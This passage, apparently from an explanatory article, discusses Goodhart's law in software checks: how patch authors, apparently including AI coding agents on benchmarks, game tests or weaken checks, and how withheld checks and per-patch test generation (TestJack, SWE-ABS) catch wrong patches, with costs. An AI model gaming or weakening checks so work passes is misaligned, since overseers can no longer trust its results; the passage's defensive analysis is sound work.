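Goodhart's law applies to new checks as well as old ones, but some checks are much easier to game than others. The assertion that old entries stay the same is almost identical to the assumption it protects, so an author who cares only about passing it will still leave those entries alone, though they may backdate a refund and break a related assumption. A limit on function length is only loosely related to good design, and an author can meet it by splitting a function at an arbitrary line. Authors can also weaken the checks themselves, so a project should require someone else to approve changes to them.

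Withholding a check prevents authors from writing code specifically to pass it. In the earlier example, 20 correct patches and 10 wrong ones passed the tests. The table shows what happens if a withheld check catches six of the wrong ones.

| Withheld check | Correct patches left | Wrong patches left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Accepts all correct patches | 20 | 4 | 17% |
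| Accepts half of the correct patches | 10 | 4 | 29% |

A check that rejects half of the correct patches, as GPT-5.6 Sol's test suites did on average, does little good and wastes a lot of work. Withholding the results also deprives honest authors of feedback. If authors do see the results and try again, they gradually learn what the check requires and can write patches just to pass it.

Writing a new test for each patch avoids this, because a patch's author can't tailor the code to a test that doesn't exist yet. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues compared TestJack with SWE-ABS, a tool that strengthens tests before it receives any patches. SWE-ABS caught 9.9% of the patches that TestJack's full audit had rejected. A version of TestJack that audits only up to three patches per task and reuses the resulting tests on the others caught 72.4%.

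The cheaper version cost $4,037 for 2,931 patches, or about $1.40 each. The reported savings imply that the full audit cost about $9 per patch. However, about half of the patches that the cheaper version rejected were ones the full audit had not rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute these disagreements mainly to unclear task descriptions.

Both versions also need a reference solution to confirm that a new test is fair, and a project that is adding a feature doesn't have one, unlike a benchmark. The project can still compare the system's behaviour before and after the patch wherever nothing should change. The shop could issue a trial refund, recalculate the March statement and compare it with the one it sent. This would catch both the edited purchase and the backdated refund, even if nobody had written down either rule. But someone would have to think of checking old statements when testing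 a refund.
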